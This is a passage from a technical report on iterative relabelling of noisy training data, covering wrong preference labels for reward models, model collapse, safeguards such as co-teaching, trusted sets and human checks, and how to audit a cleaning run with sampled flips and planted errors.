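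Someone who only wants correct labels may not need several rounds. On the room task, the original model solved 88.6% of the larger layouts when given one room at a time, while the final model solved 80.9% in one go. But on addition, where the joining rule fails for most sums, the final model scored 93.7% and the original 23.2%.

### Wrong preferences

The comparisons between answers used in the second stage of training are also labels. Many developers use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found wrong preferences throughout public datasets, whatever their source, and more disagreement on complex or ambiguous requests. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a wrong preference depend on the content of the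 two answers.

As with any two-class label, reversing a wrong preference gives the right one, unless the answers are equally good. The difficulty is knowing which preferences are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how much a single judgement can reveal, even to someone who knows exactly how strongly people favour one answer. If an intact and a reversed label are equally likely beforehand, the smallest possible error rate is:

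```
error = 1 / (1 + e^|margin|)
```

A margin of 1 means that 73% of people would choose answer A. If the label is B, someone may have reversed it, or the annotator may be among the 27% who prefer B. The best possible guess of an annotator's choice is wrong 27% of the time at this margin, and 5% of the time at a margin of 3, where 95% of people choose A. A better model cannot lower these error rates, so close preferences need more annotators.

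Repeated correction also tends to speed up, because training on corrected preferences increases the margins, so a fixed threshold flags more pairs in every round. Suppose the loop reverses any preference that the model contradicts by a margin of more than 2. It leaves a pair contradicted by 1.5 unchanged in round one, but if retraining doubles all the margins, it reverses that pair in round two without any new evidence. Luo and colleagues prevent this by dividing the margins by a measure of their spread that extreme values hardly affect.

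Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, also rescale the margins. For each pair, their method mixes three treatments: reinforcing the preference, reversing it, and discouraging any strong preference. It trains with ordinary DPO at first and later corrects only where one treatment clearly stands out. In a test with a small model, they measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained with plain DPO, so 50% means no difference:

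| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| Without the option to reverse | 51.6% |
| Without the delayed start and the confidence requirement | 48.9% |

Correcting preferences too early and too freely was slightly worse than not correcting them. The averages cover four test sets chosen because they showed the clearest differences, and on two others the full method did worse than plain DPO. Cho and colleagues also warn that the margins can be misleading when the model and the starting model it is compared with share systematic errors.

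### Repeated relabelling of preferences

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, ran a loop much like the one in this report on preferences between chatbot replies. A language model supplied the first labels, and a reward model trained on them. The method kept the preferences with which the reward model agreed most strongly, reversed those it contradicted most strongly and sent a further group to human annotators. It then trained a new reward model. The table gives the new model's accuracy on test preferences:

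| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.0% | 75.1% | 74.8% | 73.5% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 75.1% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Human labels counted four times, doubtful pairs left out | 75.0% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% | 87.7% |

Five rounds of relabelling without human labels achieved almost nothing. Adding human labels for about 1% of the full dataset per round also made little difference at first, because the many remaining wrong labels outweighed them. The human labels helped only after the researchers gave them extra weight and removed doubtful pairs.

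Xu and colleagues altered the "human" labels in this experiment before treating them as the truth. They trained a reward model on the original annotations and reversed every preference it contradicted, which was 25% of the chatbot data and 20% of a second dataset of summaries. The accuracy figures therefore partly measure agreement with another reward model, which may make the problem look easier than it is.

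They tested whether the reversals were useful. A model trained with DPO on the reversed chatbot data beat the fine-tuned model in 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% for a model trained on the original data. On summaries the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%, a difference that could be chance with 4,000 test examples. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. That is plausible but not proven, since relabelling can improve a classifier while lowering label accuracy, as happened on CIFAR-100.

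In each of eight rounds, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a reward model on preferences labelled by language models and tested it on preferences that people had carefully checked. They then retrieved unchecked pairs similar to the test pairs, eight for each wrong prediction and fewer for each correct one, depending on the model's confidence. For a correct prediction with a confidence of 0.9, they retrieved only one pair. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide.

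They then cleaned tens of millions of pairs automatically and ended with 26 million. One of their models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, though this does not show how much each round contributed. The automatic stage accepted a preference without further checks if the reward model was confident in it, so any error that the reward model shared with the original label could pass.

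### How model collapse differs

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline of generative models when each generation trains on more data produced by earlier ones. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the output as increasingly uniform and meaningless. Unlike confirmation bias, model collapse can happen even when no answer is wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 stories in a dataset have a conventional ending and 10 an unusual one. A model that always writes the most likely ending would replace the unusual ones, and the next model would not be trained on them. A check of label accuracy would miss this loss of variety because each story is still acceptable.

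A relabelling loop is less exposed to collapse because it keeps the original questions and some of the original answers. If each round changes at most 15% of the answers, at least 40% of the given answers remain after four rounds. The review cites a proof that a sufficiently high share of real data is critical for stability. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also reports a result in which collapse persisted even when real and generated data were mixed.

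Checking the generated data is another defence. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studied linear regression and found conditions under which retraining on checked data improves a model. The outcome depends on how much data is generated, how strictly the verifier selects and whether its judgements are biased. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines the same question without adding new real answers, and notes that estimation errors from earlier generations can persist through later ones. A biased verifier is a particular concern in a relabelling loop because it can favour the same kind of answer in every round.

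## Safeguards inside the loop

A wrong label change persists because the model trained on it is also used in checking it. Each safeguard interrupts this feedback loop at a different step, so a practitioner can combine several.

### Held-out predictions from folds

Cross-validation, described earlier, splits the data into parts (folds) and scores each part with a model trained on the others, which keeps a model from scoring labels it has memorised. A loop has to repeat the split and train several models in every round, and each model sees only part of the data.

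The separation weakens from the second round on. Suppose the data is split into halves A and B, and the model trained on A mistakes red-coated dogs for foxes. In round one, it relabels some of B's red-coated dogs as foxes. In round two, the model trained on B learns this mistake and applies it to A. The mistake has returned to A even though no model scored an example it trained on. Training the scoring models only on the given labels would prevent this, but then later rounds would not benefit from earlier corrections.

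The evidence for folds is mixed, as the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues showed. Folds are most useful when no early checkpoints exist.

### Two networks that select for each other

Co-teaching trains two networks with different starting weights. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. Suppose 2,000 labels are wrong and each network selects 200 of them as clean. If the networks make these mistakes independently, both select only about 20 of the same wrong labels. Network B still trains on all 200 errors that network A selects, but B leaves about 180 of them out of its own selection, so A does not train on those.

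The networks lose their independence during training because both learn the same general patterns first and each then trains on examples the other selected. Their training data and predictions become more alike, and the number of errors that both miss rises from 20 towards 200. Eventually the scheme is equivalent to one network selecting its own examples, but it uses twice the computation.

Later methods differ on whether the two networks should agree. Co-teaching+ trains only on examples where their predictions differ, which keeps the networks from becoming too similar. JoCoR instead trains them to agree, on the theory that two networks rarely agree on a wrong label.

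Neither Co-teaching nor JoCoR copes well with errors that depend on the image. *Mitigating Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Bala, Behera and colleagues, 2024) reports that when artificial noise of this kind rose from 20% to 50% on CIFAR-10, Co-teaching's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 59.6% and JoCoR's from 84.0% to 60.4%. DivideMix, which also uses two networks but keeps the suspect images as unlabelled data, fell from 90% to 75%. The best evidence that a second network helps comes from the Robust LR experiment described earlier, where it mattered at 90% random noise but hardly at 20%.

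Even with several networks, each still trains on the others' wrong labels, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*. Their network has two output layers, or heads, on top of shared features. One head trains only on genuine labels and produces the proposed labels. The other trains on the proposed labels and is discarded after training. Wrong proposals can still distort the shared features, but the head that produces the next labels never trains on them.

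To prevent errors, the method also trains a third head to fit the genuine labels while contradicting as many current proposals as possible, then adjusts the features until even this head gets the unlabelled images right. With both parts, the method improved on the best earlier ones by an average of 6.3% on standard benchmarks. In a relabelling loop, the head that produces labels would need a trusted set.

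### Deciding afresh from the given labels

A loop that overwrites the given labels loses evidence that could show a label change was wrong. It can instead start every round from the given labels, as Robust LR does, and storing them takes almost no space.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and round one flips the red-coated dog to "fox" at a confidence of 0.95. In round two, a held-out model gives "fox" a probability of 0.60. If round one overwrote the given label, the label stays "fox" because the prediction matches it. If each round starts from the given label instead, the label returns to "dog" because 0.60 is below the threshold.

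A model trained on this photograph with the label "fox" will probably give "fox" a high probability again, so the flip is unlikely to be undone. This safeguard therefore works best with held-out predictions or with short training between rounds.

Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, keep earlier corrections as well as the given label. The next model trains on a weighted average of them all:

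```
training label = w0 * given label
               + w1 * correction from round 1
               + ...
               + wt * correction from round t
```

The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and are the same for every example. Suppose the given label has weight 0.2, the first correction 0.3 and the second 0.5. The given label is "dog", the first correction is dog 0.6 and fox 0.4, and the second is dog 0.2 and fox 0.8. The training label is then dog 0.48 and fox 0.52.

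With the best possible weights, this average is never worse than its best ingredient, and another round can't make it worse, because the weights could always put everything on one ingredient or nothing on the newest. In practice the method estimates the weights from a fifth of its trusted set, so the guarantee holds only approximately. Because every example gets the same weights, the method can't trust the given label more for some images than for others, as a method with separate scores for the two labels can.

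Lin and colleagues tested the averaging by training on the latest correction alone. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the end of training:

| Noise | Latest only, 5,000 trusted images | Average, 5,000 trusted images | Latest only, 1,000 trusted images | Average, 1,000 trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 40% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 43.9% | 58.5% |
| Symmetric, 60% | 47.1% | 50.7% | 21.5% | 43.5% |
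| Dependent on the image, 40% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 48.6% | 55.4% |
| Dependent on the image, 60% | 55.2% | 55.0% | 41.5% | 46.5% |

Averaging made a large difference when the trusted set was small, because the corrections were then poor. With 5,000 trusted images, it added at most a few points. Both versions compute each correction from the given label, so the experiment measures the benefit of using earlier corrections, not the benefit of keeping the given label.

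### Fresh weights and a rising share of accepted labels

A model that continues from its predecessor's weights directly inherits its mistakes. *Curriculum Labeling* (Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues, 2020) instead restarts from random weights in every round and controls how many proposed labels each model trains on. It uses unlabelled rather than mislabelled data. On CIFAR-10, it kept 4,000 genuine labels and had the model label about 41,000 other images.

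In round one, the next model trains on the genuine labels and the 20% of proposed labels with the highest confidence. The share rises by 20 points per round until it reaches 100%. Each round selects from the whole pool again, so an image that was accepted early can drop out or return with a different label. The researchers compared fresh weights with fine-tuning, which continues from the previous weights:

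| Round | Share accepted | Test error, fresh weights | Test error, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10.04% | 9.85% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.56% | 7.99% |
| 3 | 60% | 7.03% | 7.20% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.22% | 6.55% |
| 5 | 100% | 5.41% | 6.42% |

Fine-tuning was ahead for two rounds and then fell behind. Someone who stopped after round two would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The rising share of accepted images mattered more than the fresh weights. In a test with mild alterations to the images, the error after five rounds was 8.9% with the rising share, 12.9% with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 and 15.3% with one of 0.9995. The 0.9 threshold admitted about 35,000 images in the first round, when the model was at its weakest. The 0.9995 threshold admitted 13,000 to 17,000 images in every round, and the model hardly improved after the first. The rising share accepts every image by round five,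 so its advantage comes from leaving the hard images to better models. Heavier alterations narrowed the gap, with errors of 5.3% for the rising share and 6.2% for the 0.9 threshold. Raising the share in steps of five points took 16 rounds and more than 48 hours, and the final error of 5.3% was about the same as after five rounds.

A relabelling loop should not copy the last step, because accepting every proposal there would mean replacing every label.

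Restarting from random weights each round did not stop errors from persisting in a study of heart scans. In *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021) trained a network to outline the left ventricle when only three scans had complete expert outlines. They used the network to outline the remaining training scans, trained a new network from random weights on all the outlines, and repeated the cycle. Accuracy improved in the early rounds but soon levelled off. They concluded that the model could not correct the wrong outlines and that errors accumulated.

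Their explanation is that training pushes the average error towards zero only on the scans with expert outlines. If the first network draws the ventricle slightly too wide on all the others, nothing corrects the error, and the next network learns it. The heart-scan experiment with SemiSAM-O1 levelled off in the same way.

The two results are compatible. Cascante-Bonilla's team had 4,000 genuine labels and added the difficult images last, while the heart-scan loop had three complete outlines and used all its predicted outlines at once.

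Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues also found a problem with firm labels, which push hard even when the network is unsure. Suppose the network gives a pixel a probability of 0.51 of belonging to the ventricle. A firm label of "ventricle" pushes the network's raw output up with a force of 0.49, the gap between 0.51 and 1. The alternative, a penalty on uncertainty (the entropy of the prediction), pushes with a force of only 0.01 at that probability and 0.20 at 0.9. It therefore strengthens predictions the network is already fairly sure of and leaves the doubtful ones for later.

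Their full method combines this penalty with guidance from a branch trained on the expert outlines. It reached a Dice score of 86.9, compared with 74.3 for retraining on predicted outlines. However, the penalty needs the guidance, since adding the penalty to a single network with three complete outlines lowered the score from 57.4 to 43.0.

### Caps and class quotas

A cap limits how many labels can change in one round. If a loop over 10,000 labels may flip at most 200 per round, a bad round breaks at most 200, and the practitioner can check a sample before the next one. The loop should make the flips with the most support, as iterative label refinement does with its judge's most confident choices. A capped loop needs more rounds to make the same number of changes.

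There is little direct evidence on the right size for a cap beyond the tests of iterative label refinement described earlier. A cap fails when the model is most confident about its shared mistakes, because it then lets those mistakes through.

Class quotas limit how many labels each class can gain or lose. In the earlier example with 950 dogs and 50 foxes, the loop changed all 140 "fox" labels to "dog" in a single round. With a quota of 10% per class, it could have changed only 14, leaving 126 "fox" labels for the next model. The quota also keeps wrong labels in place, and 95 of the 140 were wrong.

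A class can lose accuracy even when all classes are the same size. Chen, Jiang and colleagues trained FixMatch, which learns from its own predictions above a fixed confidence threshold, on CIFAR-100 with four labelled images per class. Accuracy on some classes rose from 60% to 80%, while on others it fell from 15% to zero. Which classes did badly depended on the four images chosen and on the pretrained network, so a practitioner can't identify them in advance. Setting a quota for every class is therefore safer, but the experiment did not test quotas, and a quota based on wrong class sizes would force wrong labels into the data.

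### Features learned without labels

Wrong labels can't distort features that a network learned before it saw any labels. SimCLR, a common method for this, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, while keeping the features of different images apart. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, ran SimCLR for 100 epochs on the noisy dataset's own images and then trained on the noisy labels for 10 epochs. They compared this with 10 epochs of ordinary training from random weights:

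| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% | 59.5% | 27.3% |
| After SimCLR | 88.6% | 86.5% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 57.2% |

Detection also improved, with the F1 score of confident learning rising from 0.85 to 0.90 at 40% noise. A network pretrained on ImageNet did about as well as SimCLR at low noise rates, but reached only 33.7% at 80% noise. Most of the benefit came from the first 50 epochs of pretraining, which still require substantial computation compared with 10 epochs of ordinary training.

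The benefit was smaller for human labelling errors. Accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.5% on CIFAR-10 labels with about 10% errors, from 72.7% to 78.7% with about 40%, and from 43.9% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100N. But SimCLR also added 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100 without label noise, so most of the gain on human labels may come from better features in general rather than from resistance to wrong labels.

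Combining such features with relabelling has not worked reliably. Bala and colleagues pretrained with SimCLR, relabelled over four iterations and added the result to DivideMix:

| Accuracy with noise that depends on the image | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 90.0% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| DivideMix with pretraining and relabelling | 93.0% | 63.4% | 74.2% | 49.5% |

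The addition improved results in one setting and worsened them in three. One reason may be the selection rule, which relabels an image only if the loss on its current label stays below 1. A loss below 1 means the model gives that label a probability above 0.37, so the rule mostly selects images whose labels already fit the model's predictions and skips those whose labels look wrong.

Label-free features also don't reveal an error that a whole group shares. They may place all the pickups close together, but every pickup is still labelled "automobile".

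### A trusted set that anchors the corrections

Trusted labels are evidence that the loop did not produce itself. The method of Lin and colleagues, published in March 2026, uses them to train a small network whose only job is to correct labels:

1. Train the classifier on the current corrected labels. A second output layer on the same features learns to predict the given labels, errors included.
2. Apply the second output to the trusted images. This simulates the labels that the original annotators would have given them.
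3. Train the correction network on the trusted images. It receives the simulated label and the image's features and learns to output the true label.
4. Apply the correction network to the rest of the data, using the real given labels.
5. Average the new corrections with the earlier ones and train the classifier on the result.

On CIFAR the loop starts after 40 epochs and repeats every five. The correction steps take about 6% of the training time.

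The correction network works best with features from inside the classifier. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise and 5,000 trusted images, accuracy was 62.4% with these features, 60.0% with the classifier's raw outputs and 51.7% with its probabilities. This fits Fan and Li's finding that wrong labels affect the last layers of a network most.

How much the method gains depends on the type of noise and the number of trusted images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a noise rate of 40%:

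| Trusted images | Noise | Ordinary training, best epoch | Ordinary training, last epoch | Closed loop, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | symmetric | 60.0% | 45.8% | 62.4% |
| 5,000 | dependent on the image | 45.9% | 40.1% | 63.6% |
| 1,000 | symmetric | 63.7% | 48.1% | 58.5% |
| 1,000 | dependent on the image | 47.3% | 41.4% | 55.4% |

With random noise and only 1,000 trusted images, ordinary training stopped at its best epoch beat the closed loop. The best-epoch figures are a little optimistic, since they are the highest test accuracy reached at any point. Someone in that position could use the trusted images just to decide when to stop training. For errors that depend on the image, the closed loop was clearly better with either number of trusted images.

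On Clothing1M, the method reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training. With only a tenth of the trusted images it reached 78.2%, and with half it reached 79.9%. Much of the gain comes from having trusted data at all, since a simpler method that trains directly on the trusted images reached 77.8%.

A small trusted set can miss whole groups. If pickups make up 5% of the trucks, a random sample of ten trucks contains no pickup 60% of the time, and a sample of 50 contains none 8% of the time. Without a pickup in the trusted set, the correction network has no example to learn from that "automobile" is the wrong label for pickups.

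### People who check the most doubtful labels

People can supply trusted labels where they are most useful. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on electron-microscope images of kidney tissue in *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits*. Five medical students had drawn boxes around immune deposits, often missing some or putting several in one box. Three senior pathologists supplied the reference labels.

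The pathologists began with 40 random images. The researchers then trained two models, one on all the pathologists' boxes and one only on those that the students had also found. In each of four rounds, the pathologists checked the 40 images on which the models and the students' boxes disagreed most. For the remaining images, the better model corrected the simple errors and the pathologists reviewed the difficult boxes. Until this last step, the models had trained only on labels from pathologists, so their own mistakes could not feed back into their training.

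| Labels used for training | Detection score (AP50) | Annotation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Students' labels | 48.4 | 3.5% |
| Cleaned, first images chosen at random | 64.1 | 31.7% |
| Cleaned, most doubtful images chosen | 67.2 | 26.7% |
| Pathologists' labels for everything | 70.1 | 100% |

AP50 is a score out of 100 that counts a predicted box as right if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The method closed 86% of the gap between the students' labels and the pathologists', and saved 73% of the annotation cost, assuming a pathologist costs ten times as much as a student. Random selection closed 72% of the gap, so most of the improvement came from the expert labels and the rest from choosing the images well.

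In Forhad and Shi's *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), a simulated annotator labels a growing dataset and gets 30% of the labels wrong. The method spends a fifth of the annotation budget on having this same annotator, rather than a more accurate one, recheck doubtful labels. It selects examples that are close to the boundary between classes or whose labels do not fit those of similar examples.

The study compares accuracy at an equal budget and does not report a saving. Late in training, rechecking doubtful labels gave 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 88% for rechecking random ones. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 47% and 43%. When the annotator confused similar digits, such as 1 and 7, final accuracy was 70.1% without rechecking, 74.2% with random rechecking and 84.9% with targeted rechecking. At a noise rate of 10%, targeted rechecking gained very little.

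The benefit of rechecking depends on which labels are chosen. Suppose the annotator makes a fresh, independent decision each time and is wrong 30% of the time. Of 100 randomly chosen labels, 30 are wrong. Rechecking corrects 21 of those but breaks 21 of the 70 right ones, so the total does not change. If the 100 labels are chosen so that 60 are wrong, rechecking corrects 42 and breaks 12. Rechecking therefore reduces the number of wrong labels only if the share of wrong labels among those chosen is higher than the annotator's own error rate. This does not explain the four-point gain from random rechecks, which may be due to chance.

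Real annotators also repeat their mistakes. Someone who believes a pickup is an automobile will label it "automobile" again, so a different person, preferably one with more expertise, should do the second check.

### Keeping only labels that never changed

A label that has stayed the same in every round seems safer than one that has flipped back and forth. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in their question-answering method, in which a language model uses its own earlier answers as worked examples. They added a filter so that the model used an answer as an example only if it had not changed between rounds.

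The filter showed no benefit. Averaged over eight tasks and five runs, a small model's accuracy was 64.2% without the filter and 63.6% with it, and a larger model's was 91.2% without it and 90.8% with it. The gaps are small, and the small model's is about the size of the variation between runs. The evidence is also limited because the method does not retrain the model.

A filter of this kind keeps errors that the model makes every time and throws out answers that the loop has corrected. It also leaves fewer examples to choose from. Raising the confidence threshold involved a similar trade-off. For the small model, going from 0.65 to 1.0 raised the share of right answers among those accepted from 72.9% to 79.7%, but reduced accepted answers from 49% of the questions to 28%. Overall accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.6%.

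| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | Best evidence | Main cost | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation folds | A model scores labels it has memorised | Mixed | One training run per fold in each round | Flips carry mistakes between folds |
| Two networks | A network confirms its own selection | 10 points at 90% noise, almost none at 20% | Twice the training | The networks converge |
| Deciding from the given labels | A flip erases the evidence against it | Averaging in earlier corrections: up to 22 points with few trusted images | Storage | The model has memorised the flip |
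| Fresh weights | Weights pass on mistakes | 1 point on CIFAR-10 | Longer training | The mistake is in the labels |
| Rising share | A weak early model labels hard examples | 1 to 4 points over a fixed threshold | Several rounds | The share rises too far |
| Caps and quotas | One bad round changes too much | Little direct evidence | More rounds | Mistakes are the most confident flips |
| Label-free features | Wrong labels shape the features | 4 to 6 points on human labels | Pretraining | Similar examples share an error |
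| Trusted set | The loop judges its own corrections | 8 to 18 points on image-dependent noise | 10 to 50 checked images per class | The set misses a group |
| Human checks | Doubtful labels go back unchecked | 73% lower cost than full expert labelling | Expert time | The checker repeats the error |
| Only unchanged labels | Unstable labels enter training | No benefit | Fewer examples | Errors are stable |

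## Checking a cleaning run and deciding when to stop

In round two of cleaning the invented dataset from earlier, the model and the labels agreed more often while the labels got worse. Training loss and mean confidence can mislead in the same way, because they also measure only how well the model and the labels fit each other.

### Why the model's figures improve anyway

In the earlier group of 100 similar trucks, 60 had the label "automobile", and the loop changed the 40 correct labels to match. The model's figures improve as a result:

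| | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.67 | close to 0 |
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | close to 1 |
| Predictions that match the label | 60% | 100% |
| Right labels | 40 | 0 |

The loss falls and the confidence rises because every label now matches the prediction. The first three rows would look the same if the photographs showed cars and the loop had corrected 40 labels.

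A loop can stop making changes even though many of its corrections are wrong. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) corrected labels that a language model had given to items in five collections of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. They tested two types of neural network on each collection, which made ten settings, and ran the loop until no label changed. It stopped after an average of 2.4 to 4.0 rounds, and the first round made 83% to 98% of the changes. But only 56.8% of the corrections gave the true class, and in one setting the corrections brought no net gain.

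### What to record

This log comes from an invented run on 50,000 labels:

| Record | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Mean confidence | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Predictions that match the label | 88% | 97% |
| Flips | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| Flips from "dog" to "fox" / from "fox" to "dog" | 700 / 250 | 310 / 20 |
| Flips back to an earlier label | none possible | 380 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 trusted images | 86.0% | 85.8% |
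| 200 hand-checked flips: repairs / breaks / neither | 130 / 40 / 30 | 70 / 66 / 64 |

Only the first four rows look like steady progress. In round 3, almost all the label changes between dogs and foxes go in one direction, which may mean that the model is absorbing one class into the other.

Kozal and Woźniak's *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling* (2023) shows such a drift in a simple simulation with three classes of equal size, one of them easier to learn. New examples were added to the training data with the model's own label when its confidence exceeded 0.95, and with the true label when it fell below 0.7. Even with these true labels, the easy class grew from a third of the training data to about 40%. In a second simulation, an imbalance of 1 to 4 grew to nearly 1 to 5.

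Counting flips back to an earlier label requires a history of every example's labels. A flip back can undo either the loop's own mistake or a correct repair, so the count alone reveals little about accuracy. It does show what share of label changes are reversals, here almost a third, and a person should look at the examples involved.

The trusted set works as a check only if no part of the loop trains on it. The drop from 86.0% to 85.8% is a difference of two images, which is too small to mean anything.

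### Auditing a sample of flips

The hand-checked sample is the most direct evidence about the labels. The practitioner draws flips at random from the current round and shows a checker each example with the old and new labels in random order, without marking which is which. The checker picks one label, both or neither. A repair scores +1, a break −1 and anything else 0:

```
g = (repairs - breaks) / n                         # net gain per flip
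s = sqrt( ((repairs + breaks)/n - g*g) / n )       # standard error
95% interval: from g - 1.96*s to g + 1.96*s
```

In round 1, g is (130 − 40)/200 = 0.45 and s is 0.057, so the interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.56. Over 5,000 flips, that is a gain of roughly 1,700 to 2,800 correct labels. With the same proportions, even 50 checks would have given an interval of 0.23 to 0.67, still well above zero.

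In round 3, g is (70 − 66)/200 = 0.02 and the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Over 1,200 flips, that is anything from a loss of about 110 correct labels to a gain of about 160. This doesn't justify running another round or keeping the flips from this one. Confirming a gain as small as 0.02 would take about 6,500 checks, which is more than the number of flips.

Auditing the flips before applying them saves a training run if the result is bad. The sample should contain only the current round's changes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* did this by auditing only the labels for the problem size added in each round. Including older labels would have made the decline look smaller.

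The result of an audit depends on how carefully people check the labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had both crowd workers and experts review suspect ImageNet labels. The workers spent 5 seconds on each label and the experts spent 67. Both groups found that about 42% of the labels were wrong, but the workers accepted the model's proposal for 24.7% of the images and the experts for only 17.7%, because the experts more often rejected both the original label and the proposal. A hurried audit will therefore count some flips as repairs when they only replace one wrong label with another. At 67 seconds each, checking 200 flips takes less than four hours.

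A second model is a poor substitute for a human checker. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared one person's labels with the judgements of two image-and-text models on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The person, who labelled the images without seeing the existing labels, found 10% of those labels wrong, while the models found 4% wrong.

The interval above assumes a sample size chosen in advance. Anyone who recalculates it every few checks and stops as soon as it excludes zero will too often declare a useless round a success. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid whenever the checker stops. Its method also checks more labels from groups whose error rate is uncertain. It needed a median of 790 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels in CIFAR-10's crowd labels to within 2 points, compared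 with 980 with random selection and 4,035 for an earlier method with the same guarantee.

They also warn that a single error rate can hide the errors that matter. In wildlife records from Kenya, the original labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, but the experts' corrected labels gave 4.94. Mislabelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species to the count, while confusing two common antelopes changes the score very little.

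### Errors that the loop never flagged

Auditing only the flips misses the wrong labels that the loop left unchanged. Li, Fan and colleagues tested their gradient method on the majority-vote labels for CIFAR-10. Between 90% and 96% of the labels it flagged were wrong, so an audit of only those labels would look excellent, but the method found only about half of the errors.

A second random sample, from the labels that the loop never flagged, fills the gap. In the invented run, 45,000 labels are in this group after round 1. If a checker finds 18 errors among 300 of them, the estimate is 6%, or 2,700 wrong labels, with an interval of about 1,500 to 3,900. Combining the two samples gives the state of the whole dataset:

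| | Wrong before round 1 | Wrong after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 flipped labels | 80%, or 4,000 | 35%, or 1,750 |
| 45,000 labels never flagged | 6%, or 2,700 | 6%, or 2,700 |
| Total | 6,700 (13.4%) | 4,450 (8.9%) |

The loop flagged 4,000 of 6,700 errors, or 60%. Most of the remaining errors are in labels that the selection step classifies as clean, so repeating the same step is unlikely to find them.

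Northcutt and his co-authors needed this second sample for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Confident learning flagged 11% of the labels, and crowd workers confirmed that 6% of the whole set were errors. Experts then checked 1,000 of the images that had not been flagged and judged 16% of them mislabelled, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%.

That figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. More than half of the errors in the experts' second sample were images where the original label and the model's alternative were both right. Without such images, the estimate drops to about 9%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled the whole set from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Guo compared this relabelling with an earlier one by people and found that, for 14% of the images, the two differ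 on whether the original label is right. Practitioners should therefore decide before the audit how to count images with two right answers.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors test the selection step without further hand-checking. Before round 1, the practitioner takes 500 labels that someone has already checked, changes them to wrong ones and keeps a list. The model must train on them with the rest of the data, because it can't memorise a planted label it has never seen.

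If the loop flags 400 of the 500 altered labels, it finds about 80% of errors of this kind, give or take 3.5 points. If it changes 300 of those 400 back to the original label, its proposals are right for three quarters of the errors it flags. A second list of 500 checked, unaltered labels shows how often the loop breaks a correct label. Both lists should include enough examples from rare classes to show whether the loop treats them differently.

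Planted errors are more realistic if they use the same pairs of classes that the audit found in the repairs, such as dogs and foxes. Like other artificial noise, these errors are still usually easier to find than real ones. A result of 80% is therefore best read as an upper limit, and in the invented run the figure from the second sample was 60%. The practitioner should restore the original labels of the examples with planted errors before training the final model.

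### Keeping the test data out of the loop

Suppose a test set has 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, including 50 red-coated dogs. A model labels all 50 dogs "fox" and gets 900 of the other 950 photographs right, so its accuracy is 90%. If the same model then cleans the test labels and changes those 50 to "fox", its accuracy rises to 95% although the model hasn't changed. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found this kind of inflation with three of their six correction methods.

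Leaving a test set noisy can also make the worse model look better. In an example from *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), one classifier scored 46.5% on noisy validation labels and another scored 45.9%. On the true labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%.

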